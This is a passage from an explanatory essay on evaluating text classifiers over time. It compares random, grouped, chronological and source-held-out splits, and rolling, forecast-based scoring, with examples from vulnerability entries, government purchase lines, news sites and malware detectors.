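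| Test entries | Accuracy, one path | Accuracy, up to twenty paths |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 89.2% | 97.2% |
| 2018 | 83.6% | 94.4% |
| 2019–2020 | 73.5% | 91.5% |

The CWE types form a tree, and the system moves down it from broad types to narrow ones. In the strict version, it picks one type at each level. In the relaxed version, it may follow up to twenty paths, and the answer counts as correct if the right type is on any of them. Strict accuracy is almost 16 points lower on the 2019–2020 entries than on the random test set. The paper's abstract shows a smaller gap, with "up to 97%" for random splits and "up to 94%" for chronological ones, but both figures come from the relaxed version, and the 94% is for 2018 only.

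The random split also made the new system look less useful than it was. Its lead over a simpler network that uses weighted word counts was 3.1 points on the random test set but 6.1 points on the 2018 entries.

Five years later, Dixit and colleagues reported their main results on later entries only. Their systems predict each entry's weakness type and its eight Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) components, which describe how an attack works and what damage it can do. A fixed formula turns the components into a score from 0 to 10 and one of four severity levels. Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 40,436 entries from 2022 and 2023, which took two and a half hours on a single Apple chip. They compared it with logistic regression, a much simpler method, trained on weighted counts of words and word pairs. The table gives the share of the 36,325 test entries from 2024 that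 each system got right.

| System | Severity | Weakness type | All eight components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.1% | 67.2% | 44.1% |
| Fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini | 69.9% | 70.9% | 48.8% |

The test set is large enough that even the smallest of these differences is well outside sampling error. The 95% interval for the 2.8-point lead on severity runs from 2.4 to 3.1. That interval covers only the sampling of entries, because Dixit and colleagues trained each model once and tested only on entries from 2024, before NIST stopped trying to label every entry.

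VLAI, an earlier system, has a reported severity accuracy of over 82%. Dixit and colleagues decline to compare that figure with their 69.9%. VLAI's developers split their data at random, and the data include entries from 2024, 2025 and 2026. VLAI was therefore trained on some of the entries in the newer test set, so its score on that set could partly reflect memorization. The 12-point gap also cannot be attributed to the difference in splits, because the two systems differ in their models, training data and test entries as well.

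In *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, Le (2026) discusses comparisons of algorithms that detect intrusions into computer systems. Random forests came first in one comparison, deep feed-forward networks in another and recurrent networks in a third. Le thinks differences in how the researchers evaluated the algorithms explain these different results better than anything about the algorithms themselves.

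### Harder years, smaller training sets and repeated texts

Later entries may be harder to classify than earlier ones, which can lower a classifier's score even if it hasn't aged, or they may be easier, which can hide ageing. Huang and Paul classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative, training and testing within a single period. F1 rose from 0.829 for 2006–2008 to 0.902 for 2015–2017, even though they used the same number of training reviews from each period. Something about the way people wrote reviews had made them easier to classify.

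The possibility that later entries are harder to classify matters little to someone who only wants to know how well the classifier will do next year, since the score should be lower if next year's entries are harder. It matters more to someone deciding whether to retrain, because retraining won't make the entries any easier. Huang and Paul's design can separate the effect of harder entries from that of an out-of-date classifier. It trains one classifier on the earlier period and another, with equally many entries, on part of the later period, then tests both on the later period. If both do badly, the entries are hard, but if only the one trained on the earlier period does, it is out of date. On sentences from the platforms of US political parties, training on a different period lowered F1 by up to 40 points, so most of that loss was due to the passage of time.

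Another worry is that a chronological split leaves less data for training. Das and colleagues' random split did provide more, about 57,700 entries against 46,003. When they added the 2018 entries to the chronological training set, it grew to 60,179 entries and accuracy on 2019–2020 rose from 73.5% to 76.7%, still 12.5 points below the result on the random split. A shortage of training data can't explain the remaining gap, because the chronological training set was now the larger one. The improvement does suggest that chronological scores somewhat underestimate accuracy for teams that retrain on all their entries, including those from the test period, before they install the classifier.

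The strongest objection is that near-duplicates still cross the cut-off. Dixit and colleagues chose a chronological split partly to keep them apart, yet they note that similar descriptions can appear weeks or months after one another, and a description from December 2023 can easily have a near-copy in January 2024. Le and colleagues mention a series of entries that read "Reflected XSS in WordPress plugin" and differ only in the plugin's name and version. Many repeats can remain even after sorting by date. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) compares ways of testing predictions of how posts and scientific papers spread. Under its chronological split, every item in the test set had also appeared in training, in all four collections.

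Purchase lines may come fairly close to that extreme. The California orders that Gupta studies cover three financial years, and half of the item names are no longer than 19 characters, so buyers are likely to enter many of the same names every year. If they continue to do so, a test set without repeats would be unlike future entries, which is a fair reason to include repeats when calculating the overall score. However, that score does not separately measure how well the classifier does on items that nobody has bought before.

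## The case for keeping repeated texts and whole sources out of training

Because buyers keep entering the same item names, a random split will usually put some copies of a purchase line in the training set and others in the test set, and the classifier can label the test copies correctly just by remembering the training copies. Suppose a text occurs k times and 80% of entries go to training. The probability that a given test copy has at least one twin in the training set is about

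1 − 0.2^(k−1)

which is 80% for a text that occurs twice and 96% for one that occurs three times. On repeated texts, then, a random split mostly tests memory.

Suppliers differ in their goods and wording, much as the publishers of CVE entries do. A random split puts entries from every source in the training set, so the test score doesn't measure how much accuracy the classifier will lose when a new supplier, shop or library joins.

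A grouped split keeps copies of the same text together, in either training or testing. Gupta converts every text to lower case, replaces punctuation with spaces, reduces runs of spaces to one, and then randomly assigns each group of identical texts to one of the two. A source-held-out split reserves every entry from some sources for testing, so the classifier is tested on sources it was not trained on. Each split removes one specific advantage that the classifier may not have in use, whereas the adversarial splits of Søgaard and colleagues are meant to be as hard as possible.

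### Four splits of 1.26 million purchase lines

Gupta compared these two splits with a random split and a chronological split on 1,258,167 public purchase lines from two US states. The 343,484 lines from California are mostly short item names from state purchase orders. The 914,683 lines from Washington are full product titles from state agencies' purchases on Amazon. Each split holds out about 20% of the lines, except the chronological split for California, which holds out the last of three financial years, or about a third of the lines.

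The table gives accuracy on the most detailed codes for three of the methods. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from individual words. Nearest-neighbour retrieval finds the most similar training text and copies its code. Gupta fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model with 67 million parameters, on the purchase lines.

| | Random | Grouped | Chronological | Supplier held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
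| **California** | | | | |
| Test lines with seen text | 60.7% | 0% | 51.9% | about 45% |
| Naive Bayes | 45.9% | 40.8% | 41.0% | 33.7% |
| DistilBERT | 43.8% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 32.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 43.0% | 34.5% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| **Washington** | | | | |
| Test lines with seen text | 61.2% | 0% | 27.2% | 41.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 78.9% | 76.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| DistilBERT | 87.1% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 85.8% |
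| Nearest neighbour | 87.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

Under the random split, about 61% of the test lines in each state repeat a training text after case and punctuation are cleaned up. Most of these repeats are exact, since 54.7% of California's test lines and 60.6% of Washington's match a training text byte for byte.

Gupta then scored seen and novel texts separately. On California's random test set, naive Bayes is right on 56.0% of the lines with seen text and 31.9% of those with novel text. (Even 56% may look low for texts it has met before, but California's buyers often gave identical texts different codes.) To save memory and time, Gupta trained every model on at most 200,000 lines, which lowered the share of seen text to 58.2%. The overall score is the weighted average of the two:

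0.582 × 56.0% + 0.418 × 31.9% = 45.9%

Better models can narrow this gap without closing it. Gupta replaced the word counts in nearest-neighbour retrieval with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Accuracy on novel text rose from 29.2% to 34.8%, and the gap shrank from 23.8 points to 19.1. The fine-tuned DistilBERT had no smaller a gap than naive Bayes, with 54.0% accuracy on seen text and 29.6% on novel text.

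### Why the grouped score is higher than the novel-text score

Naive Bayes scores 40.8% on California's grouped test set but only 31.9% on the novel texts in the random test set, although the texts in both cases are new to it. This is probably because the two sets contain different kinds of purchase. Under a random split, an item that the state bought fifty times will almost certainly have a copy in training, so it counts as seen. The novel texts are mostly items bought once or twice. A grouped split holds out every purchase of some popular items, and each of those purchases counts towards the score.

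Popular items may well be easier to classify even when their exact text is new, because they tend to belong to common codes with many training examples. If half the lines in a grouped test set are for popular items, and the classifier gets 50% of these and 32% of the rare ones right, its grouped score will be 41%, even though its score on rare items is no better than before.

Gupta's alternative explanation is that grouping leaves near-copies in the training set and makes that set more varied. Near-copies do help, but they also help with the novel lines of a random split. The claim about variety is doubtful, because a random split removes a text from training only if all its copies land in the test set. Its training set should therefore contain at least as many different texts as that of a grouped split.

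The grouped score suits an office that expects to start buying new items in bulk, and the novel-text score one that wants to know how well the classifier labels its one-off purchases.

### How repeats can hide the better method

On the Washington lines, DistilBERT beats nearest-neighbour retrieval by 2.3 to 3.6 points under three of the four splits, and each of these leads is far outside sampling error. Under the fourth, the random split, retrieval scores 87.5% and DistilBERT 87.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anyone who looked only at the random split would choose retrieval and avoid fine-tuning.

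The two methods tie overall because nearest-neighbour retrieval is better on seen text and DistilBERT is better on novel text. On seen text, where retrieval can often copy the code of an identical line, it is right 95.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% for DistilBERT. On novel text, DistilBERT is right 78.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for retrieval. Three in five test lines repeat a training text, so the two advantages almost cancel out.

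The ranking changes less in California, where naive Bayes comes first under every split, but DistilBERT's lead over nearest-neighbour retrieval grows from 0.7 points on the random split to 5.9 on the grouped one. Readers therefore cannot correct a published random-split score for repeats by subtracting a fixed amount, because the right amount depends on the method. Gupta trained DistilBERT only once for each split, so another run might shift these margins somewhat.

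### Texts that are nearly the same

Elangovan, He and Verspoor measured this kind of overlap in several public collections before Gupta did, in *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021). For each test text, they found the most similar training text by comparing word counts, leaving out very common words, and averaged the similarities. Their clearest case is AIMed, a collection of sentences about interactions between proteins. A sentence that names several proteins appears several times, each time with a different pair marked. When they split the collection at random, the average similarity was 97%. When they kept all sentences from one document on the same side of the split, it fell to 67%, and the F1 of all three models they tested dropped by 13 to 14 points. BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, went from 77.9 to 64.4.

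Elangovan and colleagues also divided test sets into bands by similarity to the training data. On SST-2, the collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, accuracy rose from 85.0% in the least similar band, which held only 1.1% of the test sentences, to 96.8% in the most similar. On a collection of articles about protein interactions, accuracy instead fell from 85.8% to 77.5% as similarity rose, which they suspect was due to a difference in label mix. Their similarity measure also fails to distinguish "good movie" from "it's still not a good movie".

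A grouped split that only matches identical texts misses many near-copies, such as the vulnerability entries that differ only in a plugin's name and version. One remedy is to group similar texts as well. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, classified US vehicle recalls by the faulty component, using three text fields that manufacturers fill in. In the safety-risk field, 39% of the texts exactly copy another recall's. They therefore put recalls on the same side of the split if any of the three fields matched. As a further check, they grouped recalls whose texts in the same field shared at least 80% of their combined vocabulary. This affected 39.5% of the test recalls from the main split. The scores changed, but the description of the defect remained the most useful field for classification.

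Similarity thresholds can also miss texts that come from the same source. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of Reddit posts that includes many altered copies made to enlarge it. Under a random split, 29.1% of the test posts had nearly the same wording as training posts. Of the remaining test posts, 30.0% still shared an original with a training post. The researchers could find these only by tracing each copy to its original, which cataloguers can do only if they record where their entries come from.

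It is also easy to group entries by the wrong thing. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a collection whose entries were built around a limited set of phrases. Its developers held out whole families of entries, and no text or family appeared in both the training and test sets. Yet all 114,321 test entries contained a phrase from the training set, and the phrase determined the label. The file that accompanied the split had recorded this problem from the beginning, in a field that nobody read.

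Repeats can also be very uneven across labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of document images in which 35.2% of the test documents have a copy or near-copy in the training set. The share is 82% for specifications and 69% for invoices, since standard forms repeat, unlike handwritten letters. A random split of such a collection makes a classifier look better at some labels than at others for reasons unrelated to the labels' difficulty.

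### New suppliers, news sites and shops

In California, holding out suppliers lowers every method's accuracy much more than grouping does, and fewer repeated texts explain only part of the drop. DistilBERT loses 11.2 points compared with the random split. It would have lost about three if only the share of seen text had fallen and its accuracy on seen and novel text had stayed the same. The other eight come from lower accuracy on both kinds of text, which fell from 54.0% to 45.5% on seen text and from 29.6% to 22.4% on novel text.

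A change in the label mix is probably part of the reason. A program that gave every line the most common code in the training set would be right on 3.7% of lines in California's random test set but only 0.1% of lines from the held-out suppliers. Almost all the lines with that code came from suppliers in the training set.

In Washington's results, by contrast, DistilBERT loses only 1.3 points when suppliers are held out. Sellers on Amazon often list the same products under the same titles, so a new seller's listings there contain less that the model hasn't seen in training.

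In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) compared classifiers' accuracy on news sites they had seen in training with their accuracy on unseen sites. Each article in the dataset is labelled reliable or unreliable according to the site that published it. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, reached 96.9% accuracy on a random split but averaged 80.4% when whole sites were held out. The accuracy of logistic regression on the headlines fell from 77.5% to 67.2%.

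When the labels were shuffled among the sites, so that they no longer had anything to do with reliability, RoBERTa trained again on a random split still reached 95.0%. A model can predict such labels only by recognising the site, so the original 96.9% is weak evidence that the model could recognise unreliable news. Accuracy showed no clear decline over the twelve months after the training year, so for these models a new site affected accuracy much more than a new month did.

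News sites are an extreme case because the site fixes the label, but a supplier that sells only printer toner comes close. When Zhou and colleagues held out five different sets of sites, RoBERTa's accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%. Sites that resembled a training site with the same label were easier to classify. Gupta held out only one set of suppliers in each state, so a different set might have given a noticeably different score.

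Product classifiers show similar losses on online shops left out of training. In *Automated Extraction of Fine-Grained Standardized Product Information from Unstructured Multilingual Web Data*, Flick, Jäger and colleagues (2023) sorted products from five European shops into 37 shared categories. When the training set included all the shops, the weighted F1, which counts common labels more, was 0.99. Models trained on one shop's products in one language scored between 0.648 and 0.836 on other shops in that language. Those models also had much less training data, so the new shops don't account for the whole drop.

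Testing on new sources can also change which method scores best. Gross, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform E-Commerce Product Categorization and Recategorization*, compared two ways of combining product text and images from 40 fashion platforms. One passes each kind of data through its own small network before combining them, and the other joins them directly. With all platforms mixed, the more elaborate method scored 98.6% and the simpler one 97.7% on a version of F1 that gives partial credit for nearby categories. When they trained on the retailer Zalando alone and tested on the other 39 platforms, the simpler method scored 93.8% and the more elaborate one 91.9%.

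A classifier's score sometimes drops only slightly when it is trained on one source and tested on another. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.772 at one hospital for a system whose final stage was trained on another hospital's notes, compared with 0.787 when that stage was trained on the first hospital's own notes.

Anyone who holds out sources should decide beforehand how to handle labels that only one source uses. If that source goes into the test set, the classifier has no training examples for those labels. In *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets* (2026), a study of tree recognition from laser scans, 18 of the 33 species appeared in only one source. The study scores a species in a held-out source only if other sources provide training examples. The same rule would work for purchase codes, as long as the developers also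 report how many test entries they left out.

It is also better to publish a score for each held-out source than an average. When *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, held out four sources in turn, macro-F1 ranged from 0.329 to 0.733. Malicious add-ons made up 4% of one source and about two thirds of two others. An average would not describe performance on any of the four sources, and the paper does not report one because their label mixes were so different.

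### A comparison with human reviewers

Gupta is one of the few researchers to have compared such scores with results from a system in use. The system was SpendSide, a commercial product for analysing purchases, on trial with three organisations that had loaded 920,927 lines. SpendSide first looks for an exact match among lines that the organisation has already coded, and uses its model only if this and other lookups fail, so the model mainly handles new text. In August 2026, reviewers acted on 1,084 of the model's suggestions and accepted 351 unchanged (32.4%, 95% interval 29.7% to 35.2%).

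California's terse item names resemble the text in these organisations' systems. On novel text from California, naive Bayes scored 31.9% and nearest-neighbour retrieval with embeddings scored 34.8%. Both scores fall inside the interval. The overall score of 45.9% on the random split would have been far too optimistic.

The close match may be partly luck. Each organisation has its own list of categories, and a reviewer's approval of a suggestion is different from agreement with a code that a buyer recorded earlier. The suggestions come from a single month and aren't a random sample of the lines that reached the model. Acceptance rates at the three organisations differed by about nine points, with one below both California figures and another above both, so the match holds only for the pooled total.

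Gupta also founded the company that develops SpendSide, and no independent party has checked the figures. He argues that an interested party would have produced an acceptance rate above both estimates. But he built the benchmark too, so a close match also suits him. The comparison is reasonable support for using the novel-text score in this setting, but it would be much stronger if someone else repeated it.

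### When repeats are part of the job

The main objection to grouped splits is that future entries will contain repeats too, so it is useful for a classifier to memorise them. Elangovan and colleagues concede that memorising isn't necessarily a disadvantage for a system with enough varied training data. In SpendSide's trial, the share of lines with a code rose from about half to over 98%, and most of the increase came from matching lines to records the organisations already had.

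Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, suggests deciding whether to keep duplicates based on what the tool will encounter in use. Programmers often copy whole files, so collections of program code contain many duplicates. These are of little use for a tool that suggests the next word while someone types, because people paste copied code instead of typing it. A tool that deciphers deliberately obscured programs will encounter many copied files, so its test set should include them.

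For a catalogue, the best solution is to keep the repeats but report accuracy on seen and novel text separately. Anyone who can estimate s, the share of future entries whose text will already be in the training set, can then combine the two:

expected accuracy = s × accuracy on seen text + (1 − s) × accuracy on novel text

With Gupta's figures for Washington, nearest-neighbour retrieval outperforms DistilBERT only if s is above about 57%. In the random split, s is about 61%, just above that threshold. In the chronological split, which is closer to what an installed classifier would face, s is 27% and DistilBERT is clearly better.

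The accuracies on seen and novel text should come from later entries where possible. When naive Bayes's scores on seen and novel text from California's random split are weighted by the chronological split's share of repeats, 51.9%, the formula predicts an accuracy of 44.4%. The actual chronological score was 41.0%, so time lowered accuracy in some way that the share of repeats does not capture. It is also worth checking that seen text is easier to classify. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of time series collections, a classifier usually did much better on test cases that also occurred in training. But on one collection it got 36.5% of the repeated cases right and 75.2% of the others, because some of the copies had conflicting labels.

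Scoring seen and novel text separately can also help an office design a better system. In Washington, nearest-neighbour retrieval does better on seen text and DistilBERT does better on novel text, so an office could use retrieval for any line it has coded before and DistilBERT for everything else. This combination would score about 89% on the random test set, higher than either method alone.

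## The case for a series of dated scores

A chronological split might have given a different score with a different cut-off date, and the standard error doesn't cover this variation. Dixit and colleagues' test set, for example, is very large, but all of it comes from 2024. The alternative is to score a classifier separately on several periods, publish each score with its dates, and forecast the next score from the series.

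A single split also relies on the catalogue changing at a steady pace. Developers can use a series to check how much that pace has varied so far.

### Rolling evaluation

Rolling evaluation repeats the chronological split at one cut-off date after another:

1. Divide the catalogue into periods of equal length, each with enough labelled entries for a usable score.
2. Train on the entries up to the end of the first period.
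3. Score the classifier on each later period separately.
4. Move the cut-off forward by one period, retrain and score again, until only one period is left for testing.

The results go in a table with a row for each training period and a column for each test period. Agarwal and Nenkova (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to find the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. The F1 scores below come from their paper, *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*.

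| Trained on | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| 2015 | | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2016 | | | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| 2017 | | | | 68.6 | 78.3 |
| 2018 | | | | | 80.0 |

Each row shows one classifier's scores over time without retraining, and each column compares classifiers of different ages on the same tweets. A team that retrains every year should base its forecast on the first figure in each row (67.5, 72.0, 70.3, 68.6, 80.0), which is the score one year after training.

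Agarwal and Nenkova used 2,000 tweets from a single year for each row, so every training set was the same size. Most teams would retrain on everything they have, so their tables would mix the benefit of newer entries with the benefit of more entries. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) built cumulative tables like these, which they call drift matrices. They held out 30% of each period, trained on the rest of every period up to the cut-off, and tested on the held-out entries and all later ones. They summarise each table by the average score on the last period in training, the average score on later periods, and the difference between the two, which they call decay.

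One collection contains arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025 in seven subject categories. The measure is macro AUC, the average of the AUCs for each subject. A subject's AUC is the probability that a paper with that subject gets a higher score for it than a paper without it. Twelve small networks, all built on the same RoBERTa representation of the text, had macro AUCs between about 97% and 98% on the last training year and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points on later years.

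Much of that loss may not be due to ageing. One of the networks, trained on papers up to 2016, scored 98.7% on 2016 papers and averaged 96.5% on later years. The same network trained up to 2024 also scored 96.5% on held-out papers from 2024. The later papers seem harder to classify, perhaps because more of them concern machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision, three overlapping categories among the seven.

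Low decay isn't a good reason to choose a model. Of 19 models that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, a frozen DeBERTa-v3 had the lowest decay. But its average error on later reviews was 0.849, compared with 0.797 for a small recurrent network whose decay was almost three times as large.

### Ageing and the gain from retraining

Agarwal and Nenkova distinguish deterioration, the loss as a fixed model ages, from adaptation, the gain from retraining on newer data. Deterioration appears along the rows of the table and adaptation down the columns. The model trained on 2014 tweets did not deteriorate. Its F1 rose from 67.5 on 2015 tweets to 77.8 on 2019 tweets, but a model trained on 2018 tweets scored 80.0 on the same 2019 tweets. A team that watched only the old model's scores would have seen no reason to retrain it.

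They found the same gain on three other tasks, using data grouped into three-year periods. The newspaper articles date from 1987 to 2004 and the product reviews from 2001 to 2018.

| Task | First model, next period | First model, last period | Newest model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Section of newspaper articles | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
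| Restoring capital letters | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |

Retraining helped on all four tasks, although the first model got worse on only two. On the task most like cataloguing, classifying newspaper articles by section, the first model lost six points. A network that started from random word vectors and was trained only on its training articles lost about twice as much, falling from 59.7 to 48.0. This suggests that simple classifiers trained only on a catalogue's own entries need retraining more often than ones built on a language model.

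In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict weakness types from vulnerability descriptions. They used the same number of labelled entries either from all earlier years or from the most recent year alone. Training on the recent entries gave higher average accuracy the following year in all 20 combinations of year and labelling budget, by 2.6 points on average. An office that can label only a few thousand entries should probably start with the newest.

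They also trained small language models on web text from single years and tested each on other years. Some years are harder than others, so they subtracted the error of a model trained on the test year itself. The remaining error grew with the distance between the years, and grew faster when the test year came after the training year. This counts against Cai and Ye's method of validating on the oldest entries, which relies on change looking similar in both directions.

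### Forecasting the next score

The simplest forecasts are the mean of all past scores and the latest score. Exponential smoothing is a compromise, which updates a running estimate s with each new score y:

new s = α · y + (1 − α) · old s

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the latest score counts for half of the forecast, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. The running estimate starts at the first score. The table applies all three methods to two invented classifiers with five yearly accuracies each.

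| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in years 1 to 5 | 78, 77, 74, 73, 70 | 72, 75, 71, 74, 70 |
| Accuracy in year 6 | 69 | 73 |
| Forecast from the mean | 74.4 (error 5.4) | 72.4 (error 0.6) |
| Forecast from the latest score | 70.0 (error 1.0) | 70.0 (error 3.0) |
| Forecast from smoothing | 72.2 (error 3.2) | 71.6 (error 1.4) |

The latest score works best for A, whose accuracy is falling, and the mean works best for B, whose accuracy fluctuates around a steady level. Smoothing comes second for both, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which kind of series they have. Fitting a straight line would have done even better than the latest score for A, with a forecast of 68.4, but would have missed B's score by 2.1 points.

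### Nineteen models on twelve dated collections

Thomas and colleagues compared such forecasts on a large scale. They used 13 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families and ran the six Qwen3 models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 19. They scored all of them on 12 collections with dated entries. Four of these closely resemble the work of a catalogue:

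- weakness types for 132,103 vulnerabilities (2017–2025)
- MeSH headings, the subject terms of the US National Library of Medicine, for 160,000 biomedical articles (2010–2025)
- patent classes for 190,000 US patents (2006–2024)
- one of 172 arXiv categories for about two million papers (2007–2022)

The others include vulnerability severity, legal citations and questions about the news. Each method forecast a model's score for every year or month with enough history, using only earlier periods. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

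| Forecast | Yearly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using the latest score instead of the mean reduced the error by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly ones. Chronos-2, a neural network trained to forecast time series in general, reduced it by 37% and 38% respectively. Two other classical methods had errors between those of the straight line and exponential smoothing.

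The yearly results support a late test set as much as a series. A chronological split that tests on the most recent year already gives the latest yearly score, and Chronos-2 improved on that score by only 0.06 points. For monthly scores, the improvement was 0.4 points, and plain exponential smoothing achieved almost all of it.

Sampling error probably explains much of this difference. The weakness-type collection has about 1,200 entries a month, so two monthly scores would differ by about 1.5 points on average even if a model's true accuracy stayed at 70%. Averaging several months removes some of this noise, while a forecast based on only the latest score includes all of it.

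Most catalogue classifiers are trained on their collections, but Thomas and colleagues gave these models instructions instead. The series therefore show how the entries changed, not how a classifier aged. Many of the entries are also older than the models, whose training text may have included them. The researchers could check whether this mattered on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. Forecasting with the latest monthly score reduced the error by 45% overall, and by 49% for months after each model's training data ended. None of the more elaborate methods beat the latest score there.

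### When the best method depends on the year

A forecast can also help a team choose between models. Thomas and colleagues drew up shortlists from the 19 models and used each method to pick the model with the highest forecast. With yearly scores, the latest score and Chronos-2 each led to the best model more often than the mean did, and roughly halved the share of picks that were more than two points worse than the best. The mean did worst on the arXiv categories, where it selected Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years, although Qwen3 32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of them. Llama had scored better on the oldest papers, which kept its mean high.

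With monthly scores, however, choosing models by the latest score gave worse results than choosing by the mean, even though the latest score gave more accurate forecasts. The latest score largely reflects changes that affect all the models, such as a drop in a month with harder entries. Following these changes improves every forecast but can't improve the ranking. After the researchers removed the error that all models shared, the latest score's advantage over the mean shrank from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23%.

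Malware researchers have worked on dated scores for longer. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) proposed rules for testing programs that detect malicious Android apps. All training apps must be older than all test apps, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same periods, and the share of malicious apps in the test set must be realistic. A larger study with the same title (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin, a well-known detector, had an F1 of 0.85 under ten-fold cross-validation, but 0.47 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the four following years.

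Their measure, area under time (AUT), condenses a series of scores f₁ to f_N into one number:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ (f_k + f_(k+1))/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

AUT is the area under a line chart of the scores, divided by the length of the time axis, so a classifier that is always right gets 1. It describes a whole period and is not a forecast. In the invented example, classifier A has an AUT of 0.745 and classifier B has 0.728, yet B scores four points higher in year six.

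AUT still depends on where the series begins. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained five detectors on one year of apps at a time and calculated the AUT over the next year. Three of them did as follows on one of the two collections:

| Detector | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
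| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

MalScan ranks last of the three in each of the first three years and first in the fourth. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck, meaning that a detector can look good because its training year was unusually helpful or because little changed afterwards. They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over all the splits. This is fairer than reporting a single split, but it ignores the order of the years. Four years are too few to tell whether MalScan's 2018 result was the start of a lasting improvement, but if it was, the mean would hide it, just as it hid Qwen3's lead on arXiv.

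This evidence comes from apps, not from text catalogues. Malware authors change their programs to escape detection, so apps may change more from year to year than a library's texts would. The evidence from text is mixed. On the Amazon reviews in Holzinger and Colletti, one recurrent network ranked 13th of 19 on later reviews when trained up to mid-2014 and first when trained up to mid-2020, though it also had much more training data by then. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, found more stability in two collections of tweets and one of book reviews. The combination of language model and algorithm that did best on its own training year usually did best on other years too. But they averaged results over all pairs of years the same distance apart, which can hide changes of rank in single years. In a collection that covers six years, the result for a five-year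 gap comes from a single pair.

### Short histories, small samples and sudden breaks

Many catalogues don't have enough history for a series. Thomas and colleagues made yearly forecasts only where they had at least five unbroken years of scores, and monthly forecasts only where they had at least twelve unbroken months. The California purchase lines cover three financial years, too few for a yearly forecast. Even the vulnerability collections contributed little to the yearly results, because they are long enough to forecast only four years for weakness types and two for severity. Training time is a smaller problem. Dixit and colleagues' fine-tuning took two and a half hours, so repeating it for ten cut-off dates would take about a day.

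Shorter periods give a longer series but leave fewer labelled entries in each. With 100 labelled entries a month and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 4.3 points, so a real drop of three points from one month to the next could not be distinguished from sampling error. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 1,900 entries. A month with few entries can also distort a summary of the whole series. One collection in Chow and colleagues has only 75 apps for December 2016, and leaving that month out raised one detector's AUT from 0.46 to 0.49. The problem is worse for rare labels, since a label with 50 test entries a year has about four a month.

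A library's latest complete score may also be out of date, by a year if its reference labels arrive a year late. In the monthly results of Thomas and colleagues, forecasts became steadily less accurate as the scores they were based on got older, and the largest errors grew the most.

A forecast will also miss any sudden change that has no precedent in the series. In the table of tweets, the model trained on 2014 scored 67.5, 69.4, 68.3 and 67.8 in its first four years. The mean, the latest score and exponential smoothing all give a forecast of about 68 for 2019, but the actual score was 77.8. Scores on the 2019 tweets rose by about ten points whatever the training year, so something about the tweets had changed. If such a change lasts, a forecast based on the latest score is badly wrong for only one period, while one based on the mean of all past scores stays wrong for years.

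When a team knows the date of a break, it can start a new series from that date. For example, NIST decided in April 2026 to stop trying to analyse every vulnerability. A series started then would have seven full months of scores by early December 2026, fewer than the twelve that Thomas and colleagues required.

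## How much a changed label mix explains, and whether it can be corrected

A classifier's score can fall even though it recognises every label as well as before, simply because the labels it finds hard have become more common. In a single-label task, accuracy is the average of the labels' recalls, weighted by the label mix:

accuracy = Σ p(y) · recall(y)

Suppose a procurement classifier has a recall of 0.95 for stationery, 0.80 for software and 0.50 for consulting. If these make up 70%, 20% and 10% of purchases, accuracy is

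0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.875

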